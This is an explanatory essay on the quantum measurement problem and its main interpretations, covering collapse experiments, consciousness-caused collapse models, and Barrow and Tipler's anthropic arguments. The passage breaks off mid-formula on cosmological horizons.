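# The quantum measurement problem and what it has been taken to show about observers and minds

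## What the measurement problem is, and the physical answers to it

Quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the 1920s, describes atoms, light and the particles that make up matter. It has passed every experimental test so far. The measurement problem is a conflict inside the theory. When physicists apply its basic law of change to a measurement, they get a combination of all the possible results, but anyone who makes the measurement sees only one. The proposed solutions differ over what exists, whether chance is fundamental, and, in a few cases, whether observers have a special place in nature.

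### One electron

Electrons have a property called spin. When an experimenter measures it along the vertical, the result is always either "up" or "down". An electron that is certain to give "up" is in the state |up⟩, and one that is certain to give "down" is in the state |down⟩. Both are eigenstates of vertical spin, states in which that quantity has one definite value. The quantum state, or wave function, is the mathematical object that quantum theory uses to calculate the probabilities of measurement results.

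Any weighted sum of quantum states is itself a possible state, a superposition. So an electron can also be in the state

a|up⟩ + b|down⟩, with a² = 0.6 and b² = 0.4.

The coefficients can be complex numbers, but here they are about 0.77 and 0.63. Under the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, the probability of a measurement result is the squared size of its coefficient, so this electron has a 0.6 chance of giving "up" and a 0.4 chance of giving "down".

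A second measurement can distinguish an electron in this superposition from one that is really in one of the two states, unknown to us. If the experimenter tilts the measuring direction by about 78 degrees in the right plane, an electron in the superposition gives "up" every time. A batch of electrons with 60 per cent in |up⟩ and 40 per cent in |down⟩ gives "up" along the tilted direction only 52 per cent of the time. For the batch, one adds probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. For the superposition, one adds the coefficients first and then squares, which produces an extra term of 0.48. This extra term, called interference, is the experimental sign of a superposition.

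### From the electron to the device

Between measurements, the quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation. This change, called unitary evolution, is continuous, deterministic and linear. Linearity means that if state A turns into A′ and state B turns into B′, then aA + bB turns into aA′ + bB′.

The philosopher of physics Maudlin (1995), in *Three Measurement Problems*, derived the conflict in a few lines. A device for measuring vertical spin starts in a ready state and ends in one of two others, "reads up" or "reads down". If it works at all, then

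|up⟩|device ready⟩ → |up⟩|device reads up⟩

|down⟩|device ready⟩ → |down⟩|device reads down⟩

Now send in the electron with the 0.6 and 0.4 chances. Linearity leaves no choice about what happens:

(a|up⟩ + b|down⟩)|device ready⟩ → a|up⟩|device reads up⟩ + b|down⟩|device reads down⟩

The electron and the device are now entangled, meaning their joint state cannot be separated into one state for each. This joint state contains both readings. A better device would not help, since the derivation used no details of how the device works. Having someone look at the dial would not help either. People are made of the same kinds of particles, so the same step applies again, and the final state contains a person who sees "up" and a person who sees "down".

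In 1935, Erwin Schrödinger made this argument with a cat in place of the dial. A random quantum event determines whether a device releases poison into the cat's closed box. If our electron is the trigger, and "down" releases the poison, the box ends up in the state a|up⟩|cat alive⟩ + b|down⟩|cat dead⟩. Schrödinger thought this result was absurd and meant the example as a criticism of the theory.

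Maudlin puts the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The quantum state is complete: it specifies, directly or indirectly, all the physical properties of a system.
2. The quantum state always evolves linearly.
3. Measurements have single definite results.

We can't keep all three by stipulating that the device shows whichever reading has the larger coefficient. Electrons prepared like ours would then always give "up", but in fact four in ten give "down". Maudlin treats this as a further problem, about statistics. If two electrons start in the same state, evolve under the same deterministic law and have no properties beyond the state, nothing could make their results differ.

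At least one of these claims must be false, and Maudlin sorts the answers by which one they reject. Bohmian mechanics rejects completeness and adds particle positions to the quantum state. Like any theory that adds variables, it needs a law for them. Collapse theories reject linearity and hold that the superposition changes at some point into one of its components, with Born-rule probabilities. They must also explain when this happens. Hugh Everett's 1957 theory, the source of "many worlds", rejects single results, so both readings occur, each in its own branch of the quantum state.

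### Why decoherence is not enough

Many physicists would object at this point that the derivation left out the surroundings. Air molecules and light bounce off the dial, and they bounce differently depending on where the pointer is. Within a tiny fraction of a second the state has become

a|up⟩|device reads up⟩|surroundings 1⟩ + b|down⟩|device reads down⟩|surroundings 2⟩.

Interference between the two readings depends on how far the two states of the surroundings overlap, and with so many molecules and photons the overlap drops practically to zero. This loss of observable interference is called decoherence. The same thing happens to the electron as soon as anything else carries a reliable record of its vertical spin. The tilted measurement then gives "up" 52 per cent of the time instead of always, just as it does for the mixed batch. To restore the interference, an experimenter would have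 to collect every stray photon and molecule and reverse its effects.

Decoherence explains why nobody sees a dial interfere with itself, but not why the dial has one reading. The full state still contains both components, with the same coefficients as before. Someone who ignores the surroundings and describes only the electron and device gets a list, "60 per cent up, 40 per cent down", which also contains both. Normally we take such a list to mean that the device has one reading and we don't know which. Maudlin replies that we can be ignorant of the reading only if there is a fact about which one occurred, and if the quantum state is complete, there is no such further fact. If there is one, the state was incomplete, and the missing fact, rather than decoherence, solved the problem.

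### Copenhagen

The Copenhagen interpretation is a later blend of the views of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, who did not always agree. Bohr held that it makes sense to speak of an electron's vertical spin only in connection with a set-up that measures it. A set-up that measures spin in the tilted direction excludes one that measures it vertically, so the two results do not combine into a single picture of the electron in itself. For Bohr, the set-up and its readings are described in the everyday language of classical physics, in which a pointer is in one place.

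John von Neumann gave the textbook version of quantum mechanics in 1932. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, summarise it as two laws. The state obeys the Schrödinger equation when nobody is measuring, but when somebody measures, it collapses, jumping at random to an eigenstate of the measured quantity with probabilities given by the Born rule.

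For practical purposes, it hardly matters where the first law stops and the second begins. If the collapse happens at the electron, the electron becomes |up⟩ with probability 0.6, and the device then reads "up". The probability of "up" is still 0.6 if the collapse happens at the device, or at the eye of the person reading the dial. Only an interference experiment on the electron and device together could reveal a difference, and decoherence makes that hopeless in practice. The boundary is therefore movable, and some physicists moved it all the way to the observer's consciousness.

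That freedom makes calculation easier but is awkward in a basic law. If nature has two laws of change, there must be a fact about which one applies, and the word "measurement" does not settle it. It is unclear, for example, whether a photographic plate in an empty laboratory measures anything, or whether an atom does when it bumps into another. Maudlin compares the rule to one that holds except when it is cloudy, without specifying how many clouds or what kind. Allori and Bricmont ask what happened before there were laboratories, and quote the physicist John Bell's complaint about restricting the theory to "piddling laboratory operations". The physicist Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, adds that Copenhagen rules out a unified theory of small and large things, let alone of the whole universe.

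Bohr had better reasons for his view than his critics sometimes allow. Every test of a theory ends in a result that people can report unambiguously, such as a mark on a plate, and no one has found a way to do physics without such results. Because the boundary can be moved, its vagueness has never led to a wrong prediction. A follower of Bohr can also say that the quantum state is a tool for predicting results in a given arrangement, so the jump is a change in our predictions and needs no physical mechanism. Maudlin would count this as giving up completeness. The philosopher Décio Krause, quoted in Gibney's *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (2025), calls Copenhagen "the simplest we have" and thinks the alternatives have worse problems. But the device consists of atoms, and this reading does not explain what those atoms are doing when the pointer comes to rest.

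### Bohmian mechanics

Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s, and David Bohm again in 1952, that particles have exact positions at all times. The wave function obeys the Schrödinger equation and never collapses. It also steers the particles. For N particles without spin, the guidance equation gives the velocity of particle k:

dXₖ/dt = (ħ/mₖ) Im(∇ₖΨ/Ψ), evaluated at the actual positions X₁, …, X_N.

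Here Ψ is the wave function, mₖ is the mass of particle k and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The symbol ∇ₖΨ stands for how steeply Ψ changes with the position of particle k, and Im takes the imaginary part. Particles with spin need a slightly longer formula of the same kind.

In a spin measurement, a magnet splits the electron's wave function into an |up⟩ packet that moves upwards and a |down⟩ packet that moves downwards. The electron is at one point the whole time, so it ends up in one packet. The pointer's particles have positions too, so the pointer ends up in one place and shows one result without a collapse. The other packet still exists, but it is now too far from the particles' actual positions to affect their motion.

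In the simplest version of this set-up, the possible paths never cross, so the electron's starting height within the wave decides the result. The top 60 per cent of starting positions, weighted by the squared size of the wave function, lead to "up". If particles have the distribution given by this weighting at one time, the two laws guarantee that they have it at all later times, a property called equivariance. The Born rule follows, although the starting distribution is an assumption. Chance in this theory is only our ignorance of the exact positions.

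Allori and Bricmont, who defend the theory, stress that most "measurements" in it do not reveal a value that was already there. In a spin measurement, for example, reversing the magnet makes the |up⟩ packet move downwards, but an electron that starts near the top of the wave still goes up, which now counts as "down". The result depends on the apparatus as well as the electron, rather as Bohr said.

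The main drawback is nonlocality. The guidance equation depends on the positions of all the particles at the same instant. If two electrons are entangled, switching on a magnet near one can change the path of the other, however far away it is. Nobody can use this to send a message, because nobody can know the positions well enough to control the effect. But Einstein's special relativity does not define a single "same instant" for distant places, and Kent judges that the theory still has no satisfactory relativistic form. Its defenders can reply that, as Gibney explains, experiments based on Bell's work of the 1960s show that no theory in which particles have properties before measurement can also be local.

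Bohm's theory gives the same statistics as ordinary quantum mechanics, so experiments should not be able to distinguish them. Gibney mentions a 2025 experiment on tunnelling, in which particles pass through a barrier that would stop them classically. The experimenters argued that the measured speed did not fit Bohm's theory. If the general equivalence holds, it is more likely that they misapplied the theory to their set-up.

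### Spontaneous collapse

Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber (GRW) changed the Schrödinger equation in 1986. In their theory, every particle undergoes collapses at random moments, whether or not anyone measures it. Each collapse multiplies the wave function by a bell curve about 10⁻⁷ metres wide. The curve's centre is also random, but is more likely to fall where the squared magnitude of the wave function is large.

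Collapses occur at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶ per particle per second, so a lone electron goes some 300 million years without one and until then behaves exactly as ordinary quantum mechanics predicts. A pointer with 10²³ particles undergoes about 10⁷ collapses a second. Suppose the pointer swings left for "up" and right for "down". The first collapse of any one of its particles falls on the left with probability 0.6. If it does, it leaves the "up" component almost untouched and shrinks the "down" component almost to nothing. Because the state is entangled, this also happens to the rest of the pointer and the electron. The superposition therefore lasts about a ten-millionth of a second, under a law that makes no reference to measurement. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so a faint remnant of the other reading survives, and critics have asked how to interpret it.

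This theory makes different predictions from ordinary quantum mechanics, so experiments can test it. Most recent tests address a successor, continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), in which a random noise field acts on matter all the time and causes gradual collapse. The noise would jostle charged particles, making them emit radiation. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for the resulting X-rays in an underground dark matter detector containing several tonnes of liquid xenon. They found no significant excess. At GRW's width of 10⁻⁷ metres, their result limits the collapse rate to at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per second, a third of GRW's rate. This is the first experiment to exclude GRW's original values. The predicted signal depends on how much the radiation from electrons and protons cancels out because of their opposite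 charges. Manti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic correlation effects in collapse-induced spontaneous radiation*, have since calculated this effect in more detail for xenon and germanium.

The exclusion applies only if the noise in CSL is "white", meaning equally strong at all frequencies. X-rays test only very high frequencies, so the limit fails if the noise fades out below them. Zeng, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics*, put the strongest limit that survives such a cutoff at a collapse rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per second, some two million times GRW's rate. This limit comes from a tiny, very cold vibrating beam, and they propose an experiment with ultracold caesium atoms that would improve it tenfold. A cutoff also weakens the limit on a related model by Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose, which ties collapse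 to gravity. If the noise is white, the model's basic length must be at least about half a nanometre. With a cutoff, *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) gives a minimum of only about 10⁻¹⁴ metres.

The collapse rate also has a lower limit. Aprile and colleagues cite a common requirement that a barely visible disc of graphene, ten micrometres in radius, should collapse within a hundredth of a second, about the time the eye needs to notice it, because otherwise the theory would no longer explain what we see. Kent thinks the remaining range is so narrow that it would be "a little conspiratorial" for the true value to lie inside it. That seems fair for the simplest models, but less so for models whose noise has a cutoff. Kent also notes that collapse models still lack a satisfactory relativistic version.

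A more direct test is to put ever larger things into superposition and check that they interfere. Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) in Vienna hold the record. In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, they sent clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms through three gratings made of ultraviolet light. The clusters were about 8 nanometres across, with a mass of over 170,000 daltons (a hydrogen atom has about one), and each was spread over more than ten times its own width. Particles on ordinary paths can also produce a striped pattern, so the group varied the power of the middle grating to test which explanation was right. The contrast of the stripes followed the quantum prediction and clearly differed from the classical one. Clusters of up to a million daltons gave even stronger stripes, but they don't count towards the record because the two predictions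 coincide at that mass.

The group rates the result at 15.5 on a logarithmic scale of "macroscopicity", which measures how strongly an experiment rules out small changes to the Schrödinger equation. According to the University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity*, an electron would have to stay in superposition for about 80 million years to rule out as much. The experiment is still far from being able to test GRW's original numbers. With those numbers, a cluster of this size would collapse about once in 2,000 years, but its flight through the gratings takes roughly a hundredth of a second.

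### What physicists think

In 2025 the journal *Nature* sent a survey to over 15,000 researchers who had recently published on quantum mechanics, and to people attending a meeting for the theory's centenary. Gibney reports the 1,101 responses. Copenhagen was favoured by 36 per cent, approaches on which the quantum state represents only information by 17 per cent, many worlds by 15 per cent, Bohm's theory by 7 per cent and spontaneous collapse by 4 per cent. These figures are rough because the response rate was so low. Only 24 per cent thought their choice was correct. Among respondents who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory, support for Copenhagen was 20 per cent.

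Scientific American's reprint of the same article, *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, includes a question about whether an electron goes through both slits in a screen if nobody observes it on the way there. Of the respondents, 31 per cent answered yes, 14 per cent answered no and 48 per cent called the question meaningless.

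## Does consciousness cause collapse?

Once the boundary between unitary evolution and collapse had reached the observer's mind, some physicists concluded that the mind causes the collapse. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as how it feels to see red or to be in pain. The proposal gives "measurement" a definite meaning, since a measurement happens when someone experiences a result.

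### From von Neumann to Wigner

Many authors credit the idea that consciousness causes collapse to von Neumann's 1932 book. Laudisa (2025), in *Between Myth and History*, reread the book and found little support for this. Von Neumann proved that moving the boundary between observer and observed never changes the statistics for the measured system. He wrote that subjective perception is something new relative to the physical world, but he required only that some physical process correspond to each perception. He did not explain how collapse happens, and his remarks on the observer's mind fill about four of the book's 445 pages. Laudisa adds that a proof that the boundary is arbitrary is hard to reconcile with a belief that collapse is a physical event. That seems right, because a real event would have to happen at a definite point in the measurement chain.

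Fritz London and Edmond Bauer were more explicit in a short 1939 textbook, where they wrote of "the essential role played by the consciousness of the observer". Whether they meant that consciousness causes collapse is disputed. The philosopher Steven French argues that Edmund Husserl's philosophy influenced London, and that in Husserl's terms it makes no sense to treat consciousness as a cause that acts on electrons. In 1961, Eugene Wigner gave the classic statement of the view that consciousness changes the physics.

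### Wigner's friend

Wigner imagined a friend who makes a measurement in a sealed laboratory while he waits outside. With our electron, his argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the linear law applies to the friend as it does to atoms. After she has looked at the dial, and before Wigner asks what she saw, the laboratory is in the state a|up⟩|friend sees up⟩ + b|down⟩|friend sees down⟩.
2. If this state is complete, there is no fact at that moment about which result she saw.
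3. When Wigner asks, she will answer that she knew the result before he asked. To deny this, he would have to think that she was in a "state of suspended animation" until he spoke, which is absurd.
4. So the state in step 1 is wrong, and the laboratory was already in one of the two components.
5. If an atom takes the friend's place, the superposition is correct. The linear law therefore fails for conscious beings.

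Steps 1 to 4 restate Maudlin's three claims with a person instead of a dial. A Bohmian would reject step 2, and a follower of Everett would say that both results occurred, so nobody was suspended. Step 5 is the weakest, because the argument gives no reason why the linear law should fail at the person rather than at something between an atom and a person, such as a dial, a camera or a cat. In GRW's theory it fails at the dial, so the friend never enters a large superposition.

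Wigner himself gave up the view around 1980. Work by the physicist Dieter Zeh on decoherence convinced him that nobody can isolate a large body from its surroundings, and he began to look for a law of collapse for large bodies, conscious or not.

In 2020 Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues turned the Wigner's friend thought experiment into a theorem, known as "local friendliness". It assumes that every observed result is a single fact for everyone, and that a free choice of what to measure is correlated only with events that a light signal from it could reach. These assumptions are weaker than those behind Bell's theorem, but they still limit the correlations between distant results, and quantum theory predicts correlations above the limit. The prediction requires what *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) calls a "superobserver", someone outside the laboratory who can completely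 reverse the friend's measurement. A believer in collapse by consciousness can keep both assumptions by denying that anyone could reverse a conscious friend's measurement in this way.

Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, ran the test on an IBM quantum processor, with very simple programs as the friend. The most elaborate program stores a result and uses it to decide how much to bet on the next. On their scale, local friendliness allows a score of at most 0, and quantum theory allows up to about 0.83. The programs scored between 0.31 and 0.47. But all the parts were on one chip, and a strict test with the longest program would need them about 1.8 kilometres apart. Anyone who wants to keep local friendliness can also deny that a program with two quantum bits of memory observes anything.

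### Two observers, one result

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony raised a different difficulty in 1963. He saw "no obvious way of explaining the agreement among different observers" who look independently (quoted in Laudisa).

Suppose two devices a light-hour apart both hold a record of our electron's spin. Alice looks at one and Bob at the other. If consciousness causes collapse and Alice looks first, her consciousness collapses the whole entangled state, including Bob's device, so Bob finds what she found. But if they look less than an hour apart, no light signal can pass between the two events, and special relativity gives them no fixed order. Alice looks first in some frames of reference and Bob does in others, so there is no frame-independent answer to whose mind caused the collapse.

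The calculation gives matching results in either order, so the difficulty is with the causal story rather than the agreement. Every collapse theory has trouble with relativity, but this is more awkward for a view whose appeal was that it identified the cause of collapse.

### Why a mind that is never superposed could never wake up

Wigner's argument suggests a simple law that consciousness can never be in a superposition. Whenever a mind is about to enter one under the Schrödinger equation, the mind and everything entangled with it jump to a single component. Chalmers and McQueen (2021) argue in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* that this law fails because of the quantum Zeno effect.

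Schrödinger evolution is continuous, so a system can get from one eigenstate to another only by passing through superpositions of the two. Suppose that a brain, left to itself, would go from |asleep⟩ to |awake⟩ through the states

cos θ |asleep⟩ + sin θ |awake⟩,

with θ growing steadily from 0 to 90 degrees. (This is an angle between states, not a direction in space.) If someone checks once, at the end, the chance of finding |asleep⟩ is cos² 90° = 0. With ten evenly spaced checks, the state has turned by only 9 degrees before each one. Each check then finds |asleep⟩ with probability cos² 9°, about 0.9755, and in doing so returns the state to its starting point. The chance that all ten checks find |asleep⟩ is 0.9755¹⁰, or about 0.78. With n checks the formula is

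[cos²(90°/n)]ⁿ,

which gives about 0.976 for 100 checks and approaches 1 as n grows.

A law that forbids superpositions outright is mathematically equivalent to measuring the system at every instant, even if nobody measures anything. Under such a law, a sleeper would never wake up, and consciousness could never have appeared in a universe that began without it. One could avoid this result by denying that conscious states correspond to any quantum observable, but the theory needs a tight link between mind and brain for a definite experience to bring about a definite brain state.

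### Resistance instead of prohibition

Chalmers and McQueen therefore weaken the law. In their model, consciousness can enter superpositions, but these are unstable, and large ones tend to collapse faster than small ones. They assume that each total conscious state (everything it is like to be a subject at a given time) has a matching physical state, its physical correlate. When someone measures our electron, the superposition spreads to the device, the eye and the early stages of the visual system. Once it reaches the physical correlate of consciousness, it becomes unstable, and the whole chain soon collapses to "up" with probability 0.6 or to "down" with probability 0.4.

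The change also helps with an objection that the philosopher Loewer, in *Consciousness and Quantum Theory*, considered fatal. If collapse requires a conscious observer, the first observer could never arise, because the early universe would not evolve by the Schrödinger equation alone into a state that definitely contains one. If instead any superposition with a conscious component collapses, collapses would probably have begun too early and happened too often to fit what we know about the young universe. Chalmers and McQueen reply that the universe could have gone without collapse for ages. When a conscious component first appeared, its coefficient would have been tiny, so nearly every collapse would have led back to a state without consciousness, until an improbable one produced a conscious state. This explains how consciousness could begin, but it avoids the premature collapses only if,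 on the correct theory of consciousness, the simple matter of the early universe had no experience.

### Why the amount of consciousness is not enough

A precise version of the model must specify which physical states go with which experiences. To do this, Chalmers and McQueen use integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. IIT is contested and they do not endorse it, but it is one of the few theories of consciousness with explicit mathematics.

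Integrated information theory (IIT) describes a system as a network of units. The network's present state constrains its past and future states, and a quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much of this constraint disappears when one cuts the network into parts. According to IIT, a system is conscious if its Φ is higher than that of any system inside it and any system that contains it, and its Φ is then the amount of its consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen's simplest example is a dyad, two units A and B that swap their states at every step. In the version of IIT they use, the dyad's Φ is 1.

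The character of the experience depends on a second quantity, the Q-shape (short for "qualia shape"). To find it, we take each part of the system in turn, fix it in its present state, let the rest vary at random, and calculate the probabilities of the system's next and previous states. The Q-shape is the collection of these probabilities, with a weight for each part. Suppose A is on and B is off. If we fix A and randomise B, B will certainly be on at the next step, while A has an even chance of being on or off. If A were off instead, B would certainly be off at the next step. So the dyad's states "A on, B off" and "both off" have different Q-shapes, although Φ is 1 for both.

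This difference matters for collapse. In *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), Elias Okon and Miguel Ángel Sebastián proposed a model in which Φ alone drives collapse. Chalmers and McQueen object with the case of a person in a dark, isolated room with a screen that can show green or blue. If the screen goes into a superposition of the two colours, so does the person's experience. But there is no reason to think seeing green involves more consciousness than seeing blue. If Φ is the same in both components, it is not in a superposition, so nothing collapses and the person remains in a superposition of two quite different experiences.

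Okon and Sebastián answer that decoherence makes an exact match in Φ extremely unlikely. That may be true of human brains, but a near match would be almost as serious a problem. The speed of collapse in these models depends on how far apart the two values are, so a superposition of two nearly equal amounts of consciousness would collapse very slowly. Chalmers and McQueen therefore make the Q-shape the quantity that resists superposition.

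### Collapse as a gambling game

For the collapse itself they adapt the mathematics of continuous spontaneous localization. For a single quantity, with operator A, the modified Schrödinger equation is

dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ.

The first term is ordinary unitary evolution, where H is the energy operator. In the other two, ⟨A⟩ is the average value of A in the current state, dW is a small random kick, and λ sets the rate of collapse. When the system is in an eigenstate of A, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero, so only the ordinary evolution remains.

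Philip Pearle, who devised this kind of theory, explained it through a game called gambler's ruin. Two players start with 60 and 40 dollars. They toss a fair coin repeatedly, and the loser of each toss pays the winner one dollar, until one of them has all 100. The player who starts with 60 wins with probability 0.6, because a fair game never changes a player's expected holding. That player's expected holding must still be 60 dollars at the end, when the player has either 100 or nothing.

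The two squared coefficients of our electron, 0.6 and 0.4, play the same game. Let p be the squared coefficient of "up", and let the two components have the values A₁ and A₂. If we leave out the ordinary evolution, the equation above gives

dp = 2√λ (A₁ − A₂) p(1 − p) dW.

The random kicks push p up or down without favouring either direction, so its average value stays constant and the Born rule follows. The factor p(1 − p) makes the kicks smaller as p approaches 0 or 1, where collapse is complete. The factor A₁ − A₂ makes very different components collapse faster than similar ones. The full model has one such operator for each component of the Q-shape, so the speed of collapse depends on how different the two experiences are.

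The rate λ is a new constant of nature. Okon and Sebastián (2022), in *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model*, explain that if λ is too large, the Zeno effect returns and conscious states freeze, and if it is too small, superpositions last long enough for us to notice. Position-based theories have values that avoid both extremes, but Chalmers and McQueen leave open whether their theory does.

### Testing it

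Different theories of consciousness place the collapse at different points, and an interference experiment could in principle find that point. The easiest test that Chalmers and McQueen propose uses "Schrödinger's dyad", a two-part system in a superposition of "A on, B off" and "both off". If the two states interfere as ordinary quantum mechanics predicts, integrated information theory (IIT) and rapid collapse by consciousness cannot both be right. They think it would be "foolhardy" to bet against interference. A defender of collapse by consciousness could still say that consciousness needs a higher Φ (IIT's measure of integrated information), that collapse is slow, or that IIT is wrong.

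Experiments already count against combining rapid collapse with panpsychism, the view that even very simple things are conscious. Chalmers and McQueen cite interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, and experiments in Vienna have since shown interference in larger clusters of atoms.

At the other extreme, one could simulate a human brain in detail on a quantum computer and put the simulation into a superposition of experiences. A lack of interference would support the claim that the brain's computational structure causes collapse. Interference would count against that claim, although something biological that the simulation lacks might still cause collapse. (The paper prints "not observed" for both outcomes, here and in its discussion of an isolated human being, but the outcome that counts against collapse must be "observed".) No experiment could show that consciousness, rather than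 its physical correlate, causes collapse, since the two always occur together.

Nobody has yet built the dyad for this purpose, but McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023) designed a circuit for it in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*. Two photons travel through a pair of crossed optical cables whose outputs feed back into their inputs, and the photons' polarisations stand for "on" and "off". It is unclear what counts as a unit in this circuit. If the units are the photons, each evolves on its own and Φ is zero. The system forms a dyad only if the units are the two places the photons pass through, and McQueen and colleagues need a further principle of IIT to justify that choice.

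They also found that the model cannot be made simple. The four states of the dyad are related like the corners of a square. Neighbours differ in one unit and have fairly similar Q-shapes, while opposite corners differ in both units and have very different ones. A single collapse operator gives each state one number, which places the four corners along a line. No placement on a line keeps all four sides equal and both diagonals longer, so superpositions of some similar experiences would collapse at least as fast as superpositions of very different ones. A few operators can be fitted to the dyad alone, but a general rule needs 27 for the dyad, or 99 in the quantum version of IIT, and 385 for three units with three states each. This does not refute Chalmers and McQueen's equation, which already contained many operators, but it means that the complexity cannot be removed later.

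The test faces a more immediate problem under IIT 4.0, the newest version of the theory, because all four states of the dyad correspond to the same experience. A superposition of those states is therefore not a superposition of experiences, and observing interference in the dyad would not show whether consciousness causes collapse. Larger systems do have different experiences, but describing a single five-unit system involves more than 13,000 relations, each of which would need its own operator.

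### Imprecision, dualism and superposed experience

The philosopher David Albert objected that "conscious" has no exact meaning, so a law that uses the word is not yet a physical theory. Chalmers and McQueen reply that subjective experience is either present or absent, however loosely people use the word, and that a theory such as integrated information theory (IIT) gives an exact criterion for where it is present. Rival theories would then make different predictions, which experiments could compare. This answers the charge that the view must be vague well, but it depends on a theory of consciousness that nobody has yet established.

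Others object that the view requires dualism, on which mind and matter are fundamentally distinct. But consciousness could be a complex physical property that causes collapse. Okon and Sebastián defend this version against the worry that the same experience might occur in neurons and in silicon chips, which may have no basic physical property in common. They point out that one can still define an operator by collecting all the conscious states, whatever they are made of. This is mathematically sound, but a basic law of nature would then include something close to a list of possible brains.

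Chalmers and McQueen also think that dualism deserves consideration. Many philosophers reject it because physics seems to leave no gap for a non-physical cause, and many physicists reject collapse by consciousness because it looks dualist. If consciousness causes collapse, physics does leave a gap, so these two objections can't be used to support each other. The gap is narrow, though, because as long as collapse obeys the Born rule, consciousness only settles which of the available outcomes occurs. Chalmers and McQueen concede that creatures without experience, whose brain states caused collapse directly, would behave just as we do, even saying "I am conscious".

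The most serious objection concerns superposed experience. Wigner brought in collapse because he found it absurd that his friend could be in a superposition of experiences, but the repaired model briefly allows this. Chalmers and McQueen do not think it would be like double vision, because someone with double vision reports seeing two things, whereas someone in a superposition would report "up" or "down", or would be in a superposition of the two reports. They think the most promising view is that a superposed experience is a total experience of an unfamiliar kind, which we cannot notice or describe. Their next choice is that the subject has both experiences without experiencing them together. They admit that this is "a significant cost of the view".

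If a superposition of experiences is possible, the case for the view that consciousness causes collapse is also weaker, because the friend's state in step 1 of Wigner's argument is no longer absurd and there is less reason to think that anything must collapse it. Chalmers and McQueen recognize this problem for slow collapse. Large superpositions of experience would then be common, and it would be unclear why one should prefer their model to Everett's many-worlds theory, which has no collapse. They present the model as something to explore rather than endorse, and both say they have considerable sympathy for many-worlds.

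## Many worlds and Barrow and Tipler's anthropic reading

The astronomer John Barrow and the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler also discussed Wigner's friend, but they took the puzzle as a reason to believe in many worlds. Their book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) is about what we can learn about the universe from the existence of observers, and chapter 7 applies that question to quantum mechanics.

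### The anthropic principles

According to the weak anthropic principle (p. 16 of the book), the conditions that observers need to exist restrict what they can observe. Barrow and Tipler have carbon-based life in mind. Stars take roughly ten billion years to make and scatter carbon, so carbon-based observers could not live in a much younger universe. Because the universe expands, they will also find it very large.

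The physicist Robert Dicke used anthropic reasoning against Paul Dirac. Dirac had noticed that the number of particles in the observable universe, about 10⁷⁹, is close to the inverse square of a number that measures the strength of gravity. The observable universe contains more particles as it grows, so Dirac inferred that gravity must weaken for the relation to hold. Dicke replied that the two numbers match only during the era when stars shine, which is also when astronomers exist to observe the match, so gravity need not change.

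The other principles are much bolder. The strong anthropic principle (page 21) is that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage. John Wheeler's participatory anthropic principle (page 22) is that observers are necessary to bring the universe into being. Barrow and Tipler's own final anthropic principle (page 23) is that intelligent information-processing must arise and will then never die out. They call the strong and final principles "quite speculative" but regard the weak principle as ordinary good practice, since anyone interpreting a measurement should allow for the limits of the instrument.

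### Five ways to stop a regress

Everett extended Wigner's puzzle. If it is doubtful whether observer A can collapse the state of an electron, it is equally doubtful whether B can collapse the state of A and the electron, or whether C can collapse the state of all three, and so on without end. On page 468 Barrow and Tipler list five ways out:

1. Solipsism: there is only one mind.
2. Any conscious being can collapse a quantum state.
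3. A community of conscious beings collapses states collectively.
4. An Ultimate Observer is responsible for collapse.
5. Quantum states never collapse.

Barrow and Tipler dismiss solipsism, and they use Shimony's objection about two independent observers against the view that any conscious being can collapse the wave function. Their list omits spontaneous collapse theories, in which states collapse without any observer, and Bohmian mechanics, in which states never collapse but each measurement still has only one result. Ruling out the first four answers would therefore not establish many worlds.

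Wheeler was drawn to the idea of a community, although he saw no way to make it mathematically precise. He also defended the Copenhagen interpretation using "delayed-choice" experiments. Suppose two electrons interact and fly apart with opposite spins, and only much later does an experimenter choose the direction in which to measure one of them. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the measurement makes the spin definite, so the later choice helps settle something we would expect the earlier interaction to have settled. With light from a distant galaxy, the delay can be billions of years. Wheeler concluded that observers now bring some limited properties of the distant past into existence, and wondered whether the whole universe arises in this way. But the experimenter chooses what to measure, not the result, and both Bohm's theory and Everett's predict the same results without giving observers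 this role.

Our observations seem able to bring about only small things, such as the spin of an electron. Barrow and Tipler therefore speculate, on pages 470 and 471, that the observations of all intelligent species might gradually combine until an Ultimate Observer makes a Final Observation at the end of time, which makes the whole of history actual. They admit that this is "very vague", but it has definite physical requirements. Life must last as long as the universe does, which is the final anthropic principle, and signals from everywhere must eventually reach one another. The second requirement rules out an event horizon, a distance beyond which light that sets out now will never arrive.

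Whether there is one depends on the future expansion. Let a(t) be the factor by which distances between galaxies have grown by time t, with a = 1 today. The horizon is now at a distance of

c ∫ dt/a(t), from today to the end of time,

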